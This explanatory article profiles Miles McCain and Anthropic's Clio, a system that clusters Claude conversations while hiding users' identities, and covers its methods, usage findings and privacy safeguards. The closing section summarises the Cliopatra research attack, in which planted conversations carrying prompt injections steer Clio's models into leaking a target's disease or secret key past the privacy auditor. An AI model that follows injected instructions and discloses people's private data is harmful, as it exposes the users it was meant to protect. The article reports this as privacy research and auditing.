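# Miles McCain and Clio: studying how people use AI without reading their conversations

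## Miles McCain and the case for studying real AI use

Miles McCain is a research engineer on the Societal Impacts team at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The team is a small group that, in Anthropic's description, studies how AI affects people "both individually and collectively". McCain built the working version of Clio, the team's main research tool. Clio turns a large sample of conversations with Claude into grouped, anonymised descriptions and counts, so that researchers can learn what people use the model for without reading what they typed. Anthropic published Clio in December 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

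Developers mostly learn about a model by testing it before release. Clio is based on the view that this isn't enough. A system that will attempt almost any request has uses that nobody on the testing team thought of, and the surest way to find them is to look at what people ask. But people tell chatbots private things, so looking at their requests also puts their privacy at risk.

### Early work

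McCain worked on privacy and elections before he worked on AI. He described himself on his website, as a high-school student at Phillips Academy in Andover, Massachusetts, as an advocate for privacy and government transparency and the founder of the organisation Politiwatch. He asked people who emailed him to encrypt their messages. At Stanford University he was a research assistant at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms, and he held a fellowship at Cornell's Tech Policy Lab, according to Lawfare's contributor biography, *Miles McCain*. The Brown Institute's *Miles McCain* also lists privacy engineering at Apple and election security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. As an undergraduate he was also building Atlos, an open-source platform for investigations that rely on photographs and video.

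Another of his open-source projects, Shynet, is a web analytics tool that can count visits to a site without cookies. Clio has a similar aim on a far larger scale. It is meant to show whoever runs a service what its users do in general while revealing as little as possible about any one of them.

McCain began researching AI while he was still at school, with experiments on whether readers believe machine-written news. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages for fear of misuse. Sarah Kreps is a political scientist at Cornell. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the group early access to the model.

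For the first experiment, they gave three versions of GPT-2 the opening sentence or two of a New York Times report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and let each write the rest. The largest version was about four times the size of the smallest. For each version, they recruited about 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read either the real article or a generated one and rated its credibility. Readers found the smallest model's stories much less credible than the original. According to a summary by Kreps and colleagues, they rated stories from the two larger models as equally credible and, in one case, more credible.

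A further experiment used immigration stories from Fox News, the Associated Press and the Huffington Post. Readers saw the original, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a disclaimer about its origin. Democrats found the Huffington Post's original story the most credible and Republicans found Fox's, although no outlet's name appeared on the text. None of the stories changed what people thought about immigration, and the authors concluded that a story can seem credible without being persuasive.

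The credibility result applies to GPT-2's best work, because a person picked the stories that readers failed to tell from the Times. The researchers explain in the *Appendix* (2020) to the paper that they first threw out stories with bad grammar, wrong facts or a wandering subject, such as one that strayed from Kim Jong Un into a long passage about Easter cake. They wanted to imitate a propagandist with time to choose. The respondents were also better educated and more Democratic than Americans at large.

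Experiments of this kind can show what would happen if somebody used a model for propaganda, but not whether anybody does. In a 2020 Brookings commentary, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain had to guess how a likely abuser would use the model. They thought such a person would imitate a fringe site such as ZeroHedge rather than the Times, so they gave GPT-2 the start of a ZeroHedge article and found that it could reproduce the style. At the time, outsiders could do little more than test a model and infer from its abilities what people might do with it.

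### His part in Clio

At Anthropic, McCain joined the Societal Impacts team, which faced the same difficulty more directly. Around Claude's launch in 2023, the team had relied on pre-release tests and had no way to gauge how the public used Claude after release, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Field's (2025) profile for The Verge. The team built Clio to address this problem.

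*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the system, has 21 authors and lists Alex Tamkin and McCain as equal contributors. According to its contribution statement, Tamkin proposed the idea, led the project, and built the first proof of concept with Deep Ganguli, the head of the team. He also led the writing and the design and analysis of the experiments. McCain built the scalable system that the paper uses, ran most of the experiments, and led the consultations with civil society organisations. He also contributed to the design, analysis and text. Field's statement that McCain "built the Clio tool" is right about the working system but leaves out the prototype.

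Experts in privacy, safety and civil liberties commented on the system during its development. Tamkin and colleagues say these comments led them to run a wider set of checks across languages and explain the privacy mechanisms more clearly. The question of governments seeking access to such data also came up in these consultations.

### Who had the data in 2024

Four months before Clio appeared, Nicholas (2024) called the lack of evidence about real AI use the "use case information gap" in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights non-profit in Washington. Researchers had described many things that could go wrong with chatbots, but had almost no way to find out which of them were happening. Much of what people do on social media is public and open to study, whereas chatbot conversations are private and the records are held by the companies that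 run the chatbots.

Nicholas wrote the report for lawmakers, and its clearest example concerns elections. The AI Democracy Project had found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about voting in the United States, including incorrect polling places. Google soon stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections anywhere in the world. Nicholas argued that without knowing how many people were asking Gemini about elections and what they wanted to know, nobody could judge whether the block had mainly stopped misinformation or mainly made it harder for people to inform themselves.

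Outsiders did have some data, including two public datasets of about one million chatbot conversations each. WildChat came from people who accepted free use of OpenAI's models on a research site, and LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a site where visitors compare models. Neither group resembles the ordinary customers of a commercial assistant. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and many attempts to test what models can and will do in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A few groups had also analysed commercial chatbots. One sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 kinds of use.

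Tamkin and colleagues give four reasons the companies had for not studying their own records. Users put sensitive personal and business information into their conversations. Employees who read conversations all day do repetitive work and may see distressing material. Competitors can learn about a company's customers from published figures. And with millions of messages a day, no human team could read more than a small fraction. Having an AI model do the reading removes most of the problems of employee strain and scale, and may reduce the privacy problem, but competitors can still learn from what is published. Tamkin and colleagues accepted that risk, writing that publishing Claude's most common uses could harm Anthropic commercially but served the public interest.

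Nicholas had proposed several ways of closing the gap, each with a drawback. Users could donate their chat logs to researchers, which raises few privacy concerns but attracts only people with the interest and skill to do so. Companies could publish statistics about use in sensitive fields such as health care and education, though they might keep their methods opaque or shape the reporting to suit their own interests. They could also give researchers access to the logs, either directly or by running queries for them, but this poses the greatest risk to privacy.

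Anthropic first used Clio to publish statistics about how people used its own AI. This gave the public much more information than it had before, but Anthropic still chose the questions. The company has since acknowledged this weakness in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), writing that the analyses labs publish "often answer the lab's questions" and that only a handful of labs hold data on real use. In spring 2026, it let three outside groups put their own questions to the system.

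### Why tests before release fall short

Standard checks before a model's release include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Both depend on somebody deciding beforehand what to worry about, so, as Tamkin and colleagues write, they "can only test for issues we think to look for".

This hardly mattered for older software. A spellchecker checks spelling, as Nicholas observes, and anyone can tell from its design how people will use it. A chatbot can write poetry, assess a job application or offer a diagnosis, and the possible harms increase with the number of uses.

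Companies' methods for catching abuse after release work the same way. Trust and safety teams typically set up tools that flag particular keywords or predict particular kinds of misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024). Anthropic calls this approach "top-down" and Clio's "bottom-up". Clio groups conversations by similarity, without matching them against a list of offences, and a person then checks the groups for anything that seems wrong.

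Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. Clio revealed many accounts that were all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The accounts were working together to produce spam, which Anthropic's rules forbid. No single conversation broke those rules, so testing Claude's answers one at a time would have missed the abuse.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Its staff had red-teamed the feature but assumed they had missed something, so they also ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was using a computer. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped the safety team refine its measures and act against some accounts. They do not describe a particular danger that the earlier tests had overlooked, so this case supports studying real use less firmly than the spam case does.

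Testing before release is still necessary, and McCain and his co-authors do not suggest otherwise. Usage data comes too late to protect the first people affected by a harm. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single instance of extreme misuse, and it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. A deliberate test before release is still the better tool for an abuse that would be catastrophic if it happened once. Usage data is most useful for finding what is common and what nobody foresaw, and the researchers want its findings to shape the next round of tests.

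### McCain's own views

It is hard to say how far these arguments are McCain's own. The fully developed versions appear in papers with many authors, and the public record of his views consists only of some remarks to Field, his part in a group interview, and his self-descriptions from his student years.

McCain's comments to Field about method agree with the Clio paper. He said that models do not exist in isolation but "exist in the context of their deployments", so the team had put its effort into studying how people interact with Claude. He also said that in late 2024 his team built the infrastructure for studying election-related misuse and ran periodic analyses, whose results Anthropic's safety staff used to decide what to work on first.

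McCain said he was "pretty surprised" that the team could publish so frankly about where Anthropic's existing safety systems fell short. The paper names kinds of prohibited content that the company's automated filters often missed, including sexually explicit translations. Still, Field points out that the team's work is subject to Anthropic's approval, and public relations staff stayed with the reporter throughout the office visit. Publishing a finding that threatened sales would test the company's candour more than disclosing a fault in a safety filter that it was already fixing.

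McCain does not want to do the work elsewhere. "I am not an academic flight risk," he told Field, and gave Ganguli's pitch for the team as his reason. Ganguli values being at Anthropic partly because he has access to usage data that he could not otherwise study. The information gap draws researchers to the companies as well as frustrating those who stay outside.

His clearest personal statements on privacy are the early ones on his school website. He also took part in a 47-minute video about Clio that Anthropic released with the paper, alongside Ganguli, Tamkin and their colleague Esin Durmus. In *Clio*, a blog post on the launch, Willison (2024) quotes two passages from the video without identifying the speaker, so they are best read as the team's position. The first is that analysts work "so far removed from the underlying conversations" that the method respects what users expect. The second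 is that the team uses Clio to find topics on which Claude refuses harmless requests, then hires people to write new training examples and generates others artificially, without training on users' own conversations.

McCain has spoken most openly about the limits of usage data. A transcript ends when the user closes the window, so it doesn't show what happens next. Nicholas had given the example of a request for an email demanding unpaid money, which looks the same in the log whether it comes from a scammer or from someone whose acquaintance owes them money. McCain told Field that researchers are "left to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be". He called this a "really important limitation" and said that it gets in the way of studying some of the most important problems. It affects his own research, which includes people who turn to Claude for emotional support. He also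 expects the research to expand in "concentric circles" to people who are affected by AI but never use it. These people won't appear in the conversation records that a system like Clio analyzes.

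## How Clio works and what it found in one million conversations

A run of Clio starts with a sample of conversations, usually drawn at random from Claude's traffic, and a question to ask about each one. An analyst can narrow the sample first, for instance by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about every conversation and keeping those that get a yes.

Tamkin and colleagues published most of Clio's prompts and settings, along with worked examples from the public WildChat dataset, so readers can follow a single message through the system. In one example, a user typed "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The user was fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further on new examples) and wanted the job to use less of the GPU, the graphics chip that does the calculations.

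### From a message to a map

The team calls each question a facet. A few lines of code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns in a conversation, but others require a model to read the text. In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model. The team told it to write at most two sentences, in English whatever the language of the conversation, with no names or other proper nouns. Haiku summarized the GPU user's request as one for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model. The later stages group conversations by these summaries alone, so they cannot recover anything that Haiku leaves out.

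Clio next turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers work like coordinates, and summaries with similar meanings end up close together even if they share few words. Similarity depends on the facet. If the facet is the user's request, the GPU message lies near other questions about training models, but if the facet is prompting style, it would probably lie near other terse questions on different subjects.

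A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the groups settle. The analyst chooses k, which is often in the thousands and is larger for larger samples. Tamkin and his co-authors keep the exact values secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would be too small to form its own cluster. They also found that conversations form a continuum with few natural gaps, so where the algorithm draws the borders, and therefore how big each cluster is, depends partly on the settings.

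Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, writes a title of at most ten words and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It works from 50 summaries picked at random from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart. The GPU message went into the cluster titled "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation". In ordinary runs, analysts see only clusters that have passed size and privacy checks.

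Nobody can take in thousands of titles at once, so Clio builds a hierarchy above them. It embeds the titles and descriptions, gathers them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Sonnet propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Sonnet then merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits it best, and renames the categories to match what they now contain. The process repeats until the top level is short enough to read. The number of categories should shrink by the same factor at each level:

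n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n_l is the number of categories at level l, and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 base clusters, ten top categories and three levels, the factor is the square root of 10/1,000, or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

Clio placed the GPU cluster under "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", and placed that category under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Another user's question, about things that are real epistemologically but not metaphysically, ended up in the same top category. An analyst learns little from a label that broad and has to go down a level or two for more detail.

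Analysts can browse the result as a tree or as a map. An algorithm called UMAP makes the map by reducing the 768 coordinates to two while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. This affects only the display, not the clusters or counts. Analysts can colour the map by another facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish or the share in which Claude refused, and zoom in on whatever stands out.

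### What a run costs

Tamkin and his co-authors estimated the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations. They assumed that each conversation is 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and that the instructions add 300. Haiku reads 130 million tokens, which cost $32.50 at $0.25 per million. It writes a 100-token summary of each conversation, and those 10 million tokens cost $12.50 at $1.25 per million. Sonnet then labels 1,000 clusters for $3.75 and builds the hierarchy for $0.06. The total is $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

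The labelling estimate looks too low. It is based on one million input tokens for 1,000 clusters, but Sonnet receives 100 summaries per cluster, which comes to 10 million tokens at 100 tokens per summary. Correcting this would add $27, and asking Haiku more questions about each conversation would add more. Even at several times the estimated cost, a run would be cheap. A person reading one conversation a minute would need almost 1,700 hours to read the same sample.

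### How accurate the results are

Clio is hard to check on real conversations because nobody knows the true mix of topics in them, so the team made a dataset with a known mix. Researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude split each into narrower subjects, write opening messages on them, and continue the conversations. They varied the length, tone and language at random. This produced 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages.

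Clio summarised and clustered these chats without help. The researchers then gave it the 20 original categories and had it assign each cluster to one of them. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian.

On a second set of 19,488 chats about 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness about such subjects lowered accuracy both when it wrote the test chats and when it sorted them. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

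Clio would probably score below 94% in ordinary use. Claude both wrote and sorted the test conversations, and real ones are likely to be messier. Clio also normally has to invent its own categories. When the researchers let it do so on the test data, most of the categories were sensible, but it put many geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries by hand. Half were chosen at random, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate (93% in the random half and 98% in the flagged half). Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests. Summaries tended to keep the more harmful requests, which may be why the flagged half did better.

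Reviewers then checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The mistakes were often small, such as a request to analyse a stock being grouped with business case studies. These figures apply only to topics. That limit needed an explicit warning by 2026, when researchers were using Clio to study subtler questions.

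### What people asked Claude for in 2024

For the main study, the team ran Clio on one million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024. All came from the free and Pro versions of Claude's website, and none from business customers. The ten largest categories, with the shares that Tamkin and colleagues reported, were:

| Category | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Web and mobile app development | 10.4% |
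| Content creation and communication | 9.2% |
| Academic research and writing | 7.2% |
| Education and career development | 7.1% |
| Advanced AI and machine-learning applications | 6.0% |
| Business strategy and operations | 5.7% |
| Language translation | 4.5% |
| DevOps and cloud infrastructure (running software and servers) | 3.9% |
| Digital marketing and search-engine optimisation | 3.7% |
| Data analysis and visualisation | 3.5% |

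Together these cover about 61% of the sample. The three most technical categories (app development, AI applications, and DevOps) make up about a fifth. The shares are based on the number of conversations, so a person who opened ten chats that week counts ten times.

These categories contained thousands of small clusters. Tamkin and colleagues reported that people asked Claude to interpret dreams, give crossword hints, run games of Dungeons & Dragons, and help them prepare for disasters. Some asked it to count the r's in "strawberry", which language models were known for getting wrong.

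The public datasets give a different picture. In WildChat, one of the largest categories was digital content and marketing material, and most of it consisted of requests for image-generation prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M had a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Programming made up between 15% and 25% of conversations in each dataset.

To compare languages, the researchers used a larger sample of about 2.3 million conversations. They used language as a rough substitute for location because Clio did not then support analysis by geography. Spanish was unusually common in conversations about economics, child health and environmental conservation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic outlines most popular Claude use cases*. Chinese was unusually common in those about crime fiction and elderly care, and Japanese in those about anime and manga, economics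 and elderly care.

Constellation Research describes users as "focused on" these topics, which goes further than the data. For each cluster, the team divided a language's share of the cluster by its share of the whole sample. Chinese scored 4.4 for writing crime, thriller and mystery fiction, so a conversation in Chinese was 4.4 times as likely as the average one to be in that cluster. But if the cluster held one conversation in a thousand, that would still be fewer than one Chinese conversation in 200. A high ratio means that a topic is unusually common among a language's users, but it may still be a small part of what they do. Clio can also split one activity among several clusters with different mixes of languages, so a high ratio in one of them may not hold for the activity as a whole.

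### What use looked like in 2026

The 2024 figures describe people chatting with an assistant. By 2026, Claude did much of its work in long sessions, carrying out tasks largely by itself in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, or Cowork, a similar tool for office work. Anthropic tracks these changes in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude and what this means for work. McCain and Tamkin co-wrote the January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*, with Appel, Massenkoff and three others.

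For the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. In chat and Cowork, 17% of conversations mainly produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% guidance. About a sixth produced code or other technical work. The earlier study sorted conversations by task, and the 2026 figures leave out Claude Code, so they don't show that programming has declined since 2024.

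Continuous sampling also let the researchers follow use by the hour, whereas earlier editions had relied on samples from a single week. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests at 6 p.m. were 2.3 times their average rate, and requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These patterns are unsurprising, which is some evidence that the measurements are sound.

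The change in how people work with Claude is more important. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human message. Claude Code sessions also averaged 0.37 points higher on Anthropic's 1-to-5 rating of how much Claude decided for itself. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task, and the rest came from people asking for different kinds of task.

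In *How people are using Claude Cowork*, Anthropic also sorted 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026 into 20 kinds of work. Business process and operations was the largest, at 33.4% of sessions according to The Decoder. Much of the use was routine work that accompanies almost any office job, such as writing a status update or building a slide deck. A fixed list of categories makes it easier to compare months, but it can't reveal uses that nobody thought to include.

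### Finding abuse

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio under looser privacy rules, which let a small authorised group trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it. In late September 2024 this exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. The accounts used similar prompts, which Clio grouped by meaning where a search for matching text would have failed. Clio also found a large group of accounts using one elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and several high-traffic accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude. In each case people investigated before Anthropic removed the accounts, and the company did not ban any account on Clio's output alone.

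Anthropic also used Clio to monitor conversations when it expected trouble but did not know what kind, such as during the launch of computer use and before the 2024 American elections. In the months before the vote, Anthropic used a model to check whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely". Many of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff examined the suspicious ones more closely and removed some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. They don't describe finding a disinformation operation, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't prove that there was none.

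Clio's third safety use was to check Anthropic's other safeguards. The company runs classifiers that automatically flag conversations likely to break its rules. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. Then they compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

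The disagreements between Clio and the classifiers were more useful than their agreement. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details and the classifiers are meant to detect attempts to track or target someone. But they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the other 69% may have been acceptable, and Claude may have refused others.

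The researchers treated Claude's ratings as the truth in this comparison. They had some grounds for doing so, since Claude's ratings of the 200 hand-checked conversations had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human reviewers' ratings. But the method will not reveal any blind spot that Claude and the classifiers share.

### What Clio cannot see

Tamkin and colleagues regard Clio's results as leads that need checking before anyone acts on them. Better models could reduce some errors, such as a summary that misses sarcasm or a title that is too broad, but other limits are inherent in the method.

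Clio cannot determine what a user intends. Someone can lie about the purpose of a request, or split a harmful project among several companies' models so that each receives only a part that looks harmless. Clio is also weak at detecting rare events, partly because k-means must assign every conversation to a cluster, so a single alarming conversation may end up in a large cluster with a harmless title.

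Anthropic began a survey in 2026 to learn more about effects outside the chat, and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of how they used Claude. Of these respondents, 86% said AI had made them faster at work. Those who handed over whole tasks most often were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. But these are people's own impressions, and Anthropic cannot rule out that enthusiasts simply delegate more. The respondents were also far from typical. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women.

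Clio's results describe only Claude's users. Fortune (2025) reported in September that computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages to ChatGPT, compared with 36% for Claude. Treating Claude's users as typical of all chatbot users would therefore overestimate programming's share of use several times over.

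## Clio's privacy protections and the attempts to break them

Clio has to read private conversations to describe them, so the privacy it offers depends on what it removes before anyone sees the results. Tamkin and colleagues require that a finished description not identify any person, or any small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

### Four layers of protection

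The first layer is an instruction to keep contact details and proper nouns, such as names and places, out of each conversation's summary. After Clio groups the summaries, the second layer discards every cluster below the aggregation threshold, a minimum number of both conversations and separate accounts. Without the account minimum, one person who asked about the same problem every day could fill a cluster alone. The third layer gives the same instruction as the first to the model that writes the cluster titles and descriptions.

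The last layer is the privacy auditor, a model that scores each title and description from 1 to 5. Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2. A score of 3 means the text might narrow the candidates down to a few thousand people, which the team considers acceptable. In one example from the auditor's instructions, advice on a job application to a seafood restaurant in a named town scores 2. In another, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because nothing in it points to a particular person, and the auditor measures only how identifiable a text is, not how sensitive.

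Tamkin and colleagues don't claim that any one layer is reliable. They expect later layers to catch what earlier ones miss, but they acknowledge that the failures could be correlated. Three of the four layers rely on models, and a detail that one model classifies as harmless may get past the next for the same reason.

Clio does not use differential privacy, which would have given a mathematical guarantee of privacy. That method usually works by adding random noise, so that nobody can tell from the published result whether a given person's data went into it. This is fairly simple for a table of counts, but Clio also publishes sentences, and the team found it "difficult to apply formal guarantees" to rich text. They instead combined several imperfect safeguards and measured how much private information got through. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object in *Urania* that this kind of protection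 depends on how well a model follows instructions, which may change with the next version of the model.

### What the 2024 tests measured

The team ran the auditor on 5,000 conversations at three stages of the process. (A table elsewhere in their paper gives the sample as 25,000.) About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After the summary stage, the figure was about 1.5%. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored 3 or below.

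These results depend on the auditor's accuracy, so the team tested the auditor on 607 harmless descriptions from a real run and another 630 made by inserting invented private details into harmless ones. It classified 98% of the 1,237 correctly, making about 25 mistakes.

This is good evidence that Clio rarely publishes a name or an address by accident. It is weaker evidence about information that the auditor doesn't regard as private, because the same model both removes clusters that contain private information and measures how many are left. Also, nobody in the sample was trying to make Clio leak information.

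### Safety runs and the surveillance objection

The privacy claims apply only to research runs. In safety runs, Anthropic turns off the aggregation thresholds and the auditor, so a cluster can consist of one person's conversations, and authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Safety runs also cover some traffic from developers who connect their own software to Claude, which the published research leaves out. Anthropic tells users about this in a help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, where it calls the safety tool "a different version of Clio".

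Safety runs have looser rules because staff can't remove a spam network without knowing which accounts belong to it. The same technology can therefore be used to hide people's identities or to reveal them, depending on the settings and who has access. Users' privacy depends mainly on the system's design in research runs, but on Anthropic's internal rules in safety runs.

Tamkin and colleagues expected some users to find Clio invasive and to trust Claude less because of it. They responded by choosing to be "radically transparent" about the system and to publish findings of public value. Transparency addresses the complaint that Anthropic might analyse conversations in secret, but it won't satisfy people who object to the analysis itself. They also list misuse against civil liberties as a risk, which they try to limit with access controls, short summaries in place of full conversations, and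 limits on how long data is kept. Government demands for data also came up as a worry in the team's consultations. Clio's privacy layers offer little protection against such demands because Anthropic holds the original conversations whether or not it runs Clio.

When a research run turns up a category of prohibited use, Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the grouped data to its Safeguards team, which handles enforcement. The data doesn't identify accounts, but the team can use it to learn what to look for.

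### Cliopatra

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), by researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, describes the first published attack on a system of this kind. The attacker already knows a few facts about someone and wants to learn something private that the person told Claude. To do this, the attacker plants conversations that resemble the one the target probably had. If Clio groups them with the target's, the planted conversations push the cluster over the aggregation threshold, although it contains only one real user. The planted text also uses prompt injection, meaning it contains instructions that cause Clio's own models to include the target's details in the published description.

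Clio's privacy protections rely partly on an old idea called k-anonymity, which hides each person in a group of at least k people. It fails if an attacker supplies the data for everyone else in the group. In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines points out that specialists have known about such attacks for decades, yet the Clio paper does not discuss planted data as a privacy risk.

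Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio, built from the published prompts, rather than Anthropic's live system. They ran it on public WildChat conversations and added artificial medical ones. Each of the 100 targets was an invented patient with an age, a gender, some symptoms and one of 47 diseases, and the attacker had to name the disease. They repeated the experiment with models from the Qwen, Gemma, LLaMA and Claude families.

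Clio's first layer let much of this information through before any attack began. The small Claude model left the disease in 49% of the target summaries and the patient's gender in 53%. The small Qwen model left the disease in 73% and symptoms in 92%. These figures are consistent with the 1.5% in Anthropic's test, which counted only text that could identify somebody, so a summary about an unnamed woman with pneumonia would pass.

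The attack's best-known result is that it can extract medical histories from up to 65% of conversations. That figure comes from the copy of Clio running Qwen models, with an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker answered only when a published description matched the target and contained a disease. This happened for 65% of targets, and 98% of those answers were correct. When the copy ran Claude models, an attacker with the same knowledge answered for 17% of targets and was always right. Clio's prompts were written for Claude, so the Claude figures are a better guide to the real system.

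The attack succeeds more often when the attacker knows more about the target, and less often when Clio analyses more conversations. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it succeeded on 26% of targets when Clio analysed 1,000 conversations, 8% when it analysed 10,000, and 2% when it analysed 100,000. All of those answers were correct. There were 100 targets, so 2% is two people, which is too few for a precise rate but shows that a large sample does not protect everyone. Privacy researchers usually count even a handful of disclosures made with certainty as a serious breach, because a low average rate does not reduce the harm to the people exposed.

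Across the four model families, 163 cluster descriptions gave away a target's disease. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible score. Its explanations were that the text contained no names or places and that age and gender were common information. These scores were reasonable under its instructions, but the attacker already knows who the target is and needs only enough detail to recognise the right cluster. A test based on inserted names and addresses was unlikely to reveal this weakness.

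Annamalai and colleagues argue that the Clio paper's claim to preserve privacy is much broader than Clio's own sense of private information, which might not include an age and a disease. They also tried the attack on plainly confidential information, using requests to build an app for a named company that each contained a secret key for a web service. With Claude models, the attack recovered the key in 56 of 100 cases. However, these requests told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which made a leak more likely than in ordinary use.

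When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Desfontaines criticizes the original privacy claims but also doubts that Clio needs differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic samples conversations and doesn't share the data publicly. The second reason no longer holds, since Anthropic released the cluster descriptions from three outside studies in August 2026.

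### The Imperial College audit

Before that release, Anthropic commissioned an outside test. It gave the descriptions to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies privacy mainly from an attacker's point of view. It also gave the lab a threat model, a document setting out which attackers and harms the system should guard against. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, and Anthropic offered more if needed.

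Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives an updated threat model. It assumes a competent outsider who knows exactly how the method works and can use the open web, public records and the best available AI models. The attacker succeeds by linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learning something sensitive about them, or exposing a small group or a company's secrets. The attacker does not have to narrow the search to one person. Anthropic considers narrowing a cluster to 20 real people much worse if they wanted advice on ending a relationship than if they liked swimming.

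The Imperial researchers could not reidentify anyone or find any other violation of the threat model. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the cluster's description used wording distinctive to it. Anthropic does not count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the researchers' linking method on future releases.

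The audit is useful evidence about what a determined reader can learn from the published data. It did not test Cliopatra, because the lab received finished descriptions and could not plant conversations before Clio ran.

Anthropic thinks an outsider could plant such conversations, but that doing so would be far too difficult for the reward. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. Claude's traffic is so heavy that Clio's random sample would include few of them. Those few would have to form a cluster big enough to keep, then get past the auditor and the staff who read every description. Anthropic also considers the risk of a malicious researcher. Outside researchers never see conversations or run Clio themselves, and Anthropic tests their questions on WildChat first.

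Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher on the project, or a friend of one, could both know the questions and timing and plant conversations, a combination that neither the threat model nor the audit covers. Their attack worked almost as well on Claude models when disguised to produce harmless-looking descriptions (25% of targets, against 26% undisguised), so human review might not catch it. The main remaining obstacle is the number of conversations an attacker would need, possibly millions, but Annamalai and colleagues note that malicious users already send Claude messages on that scale.

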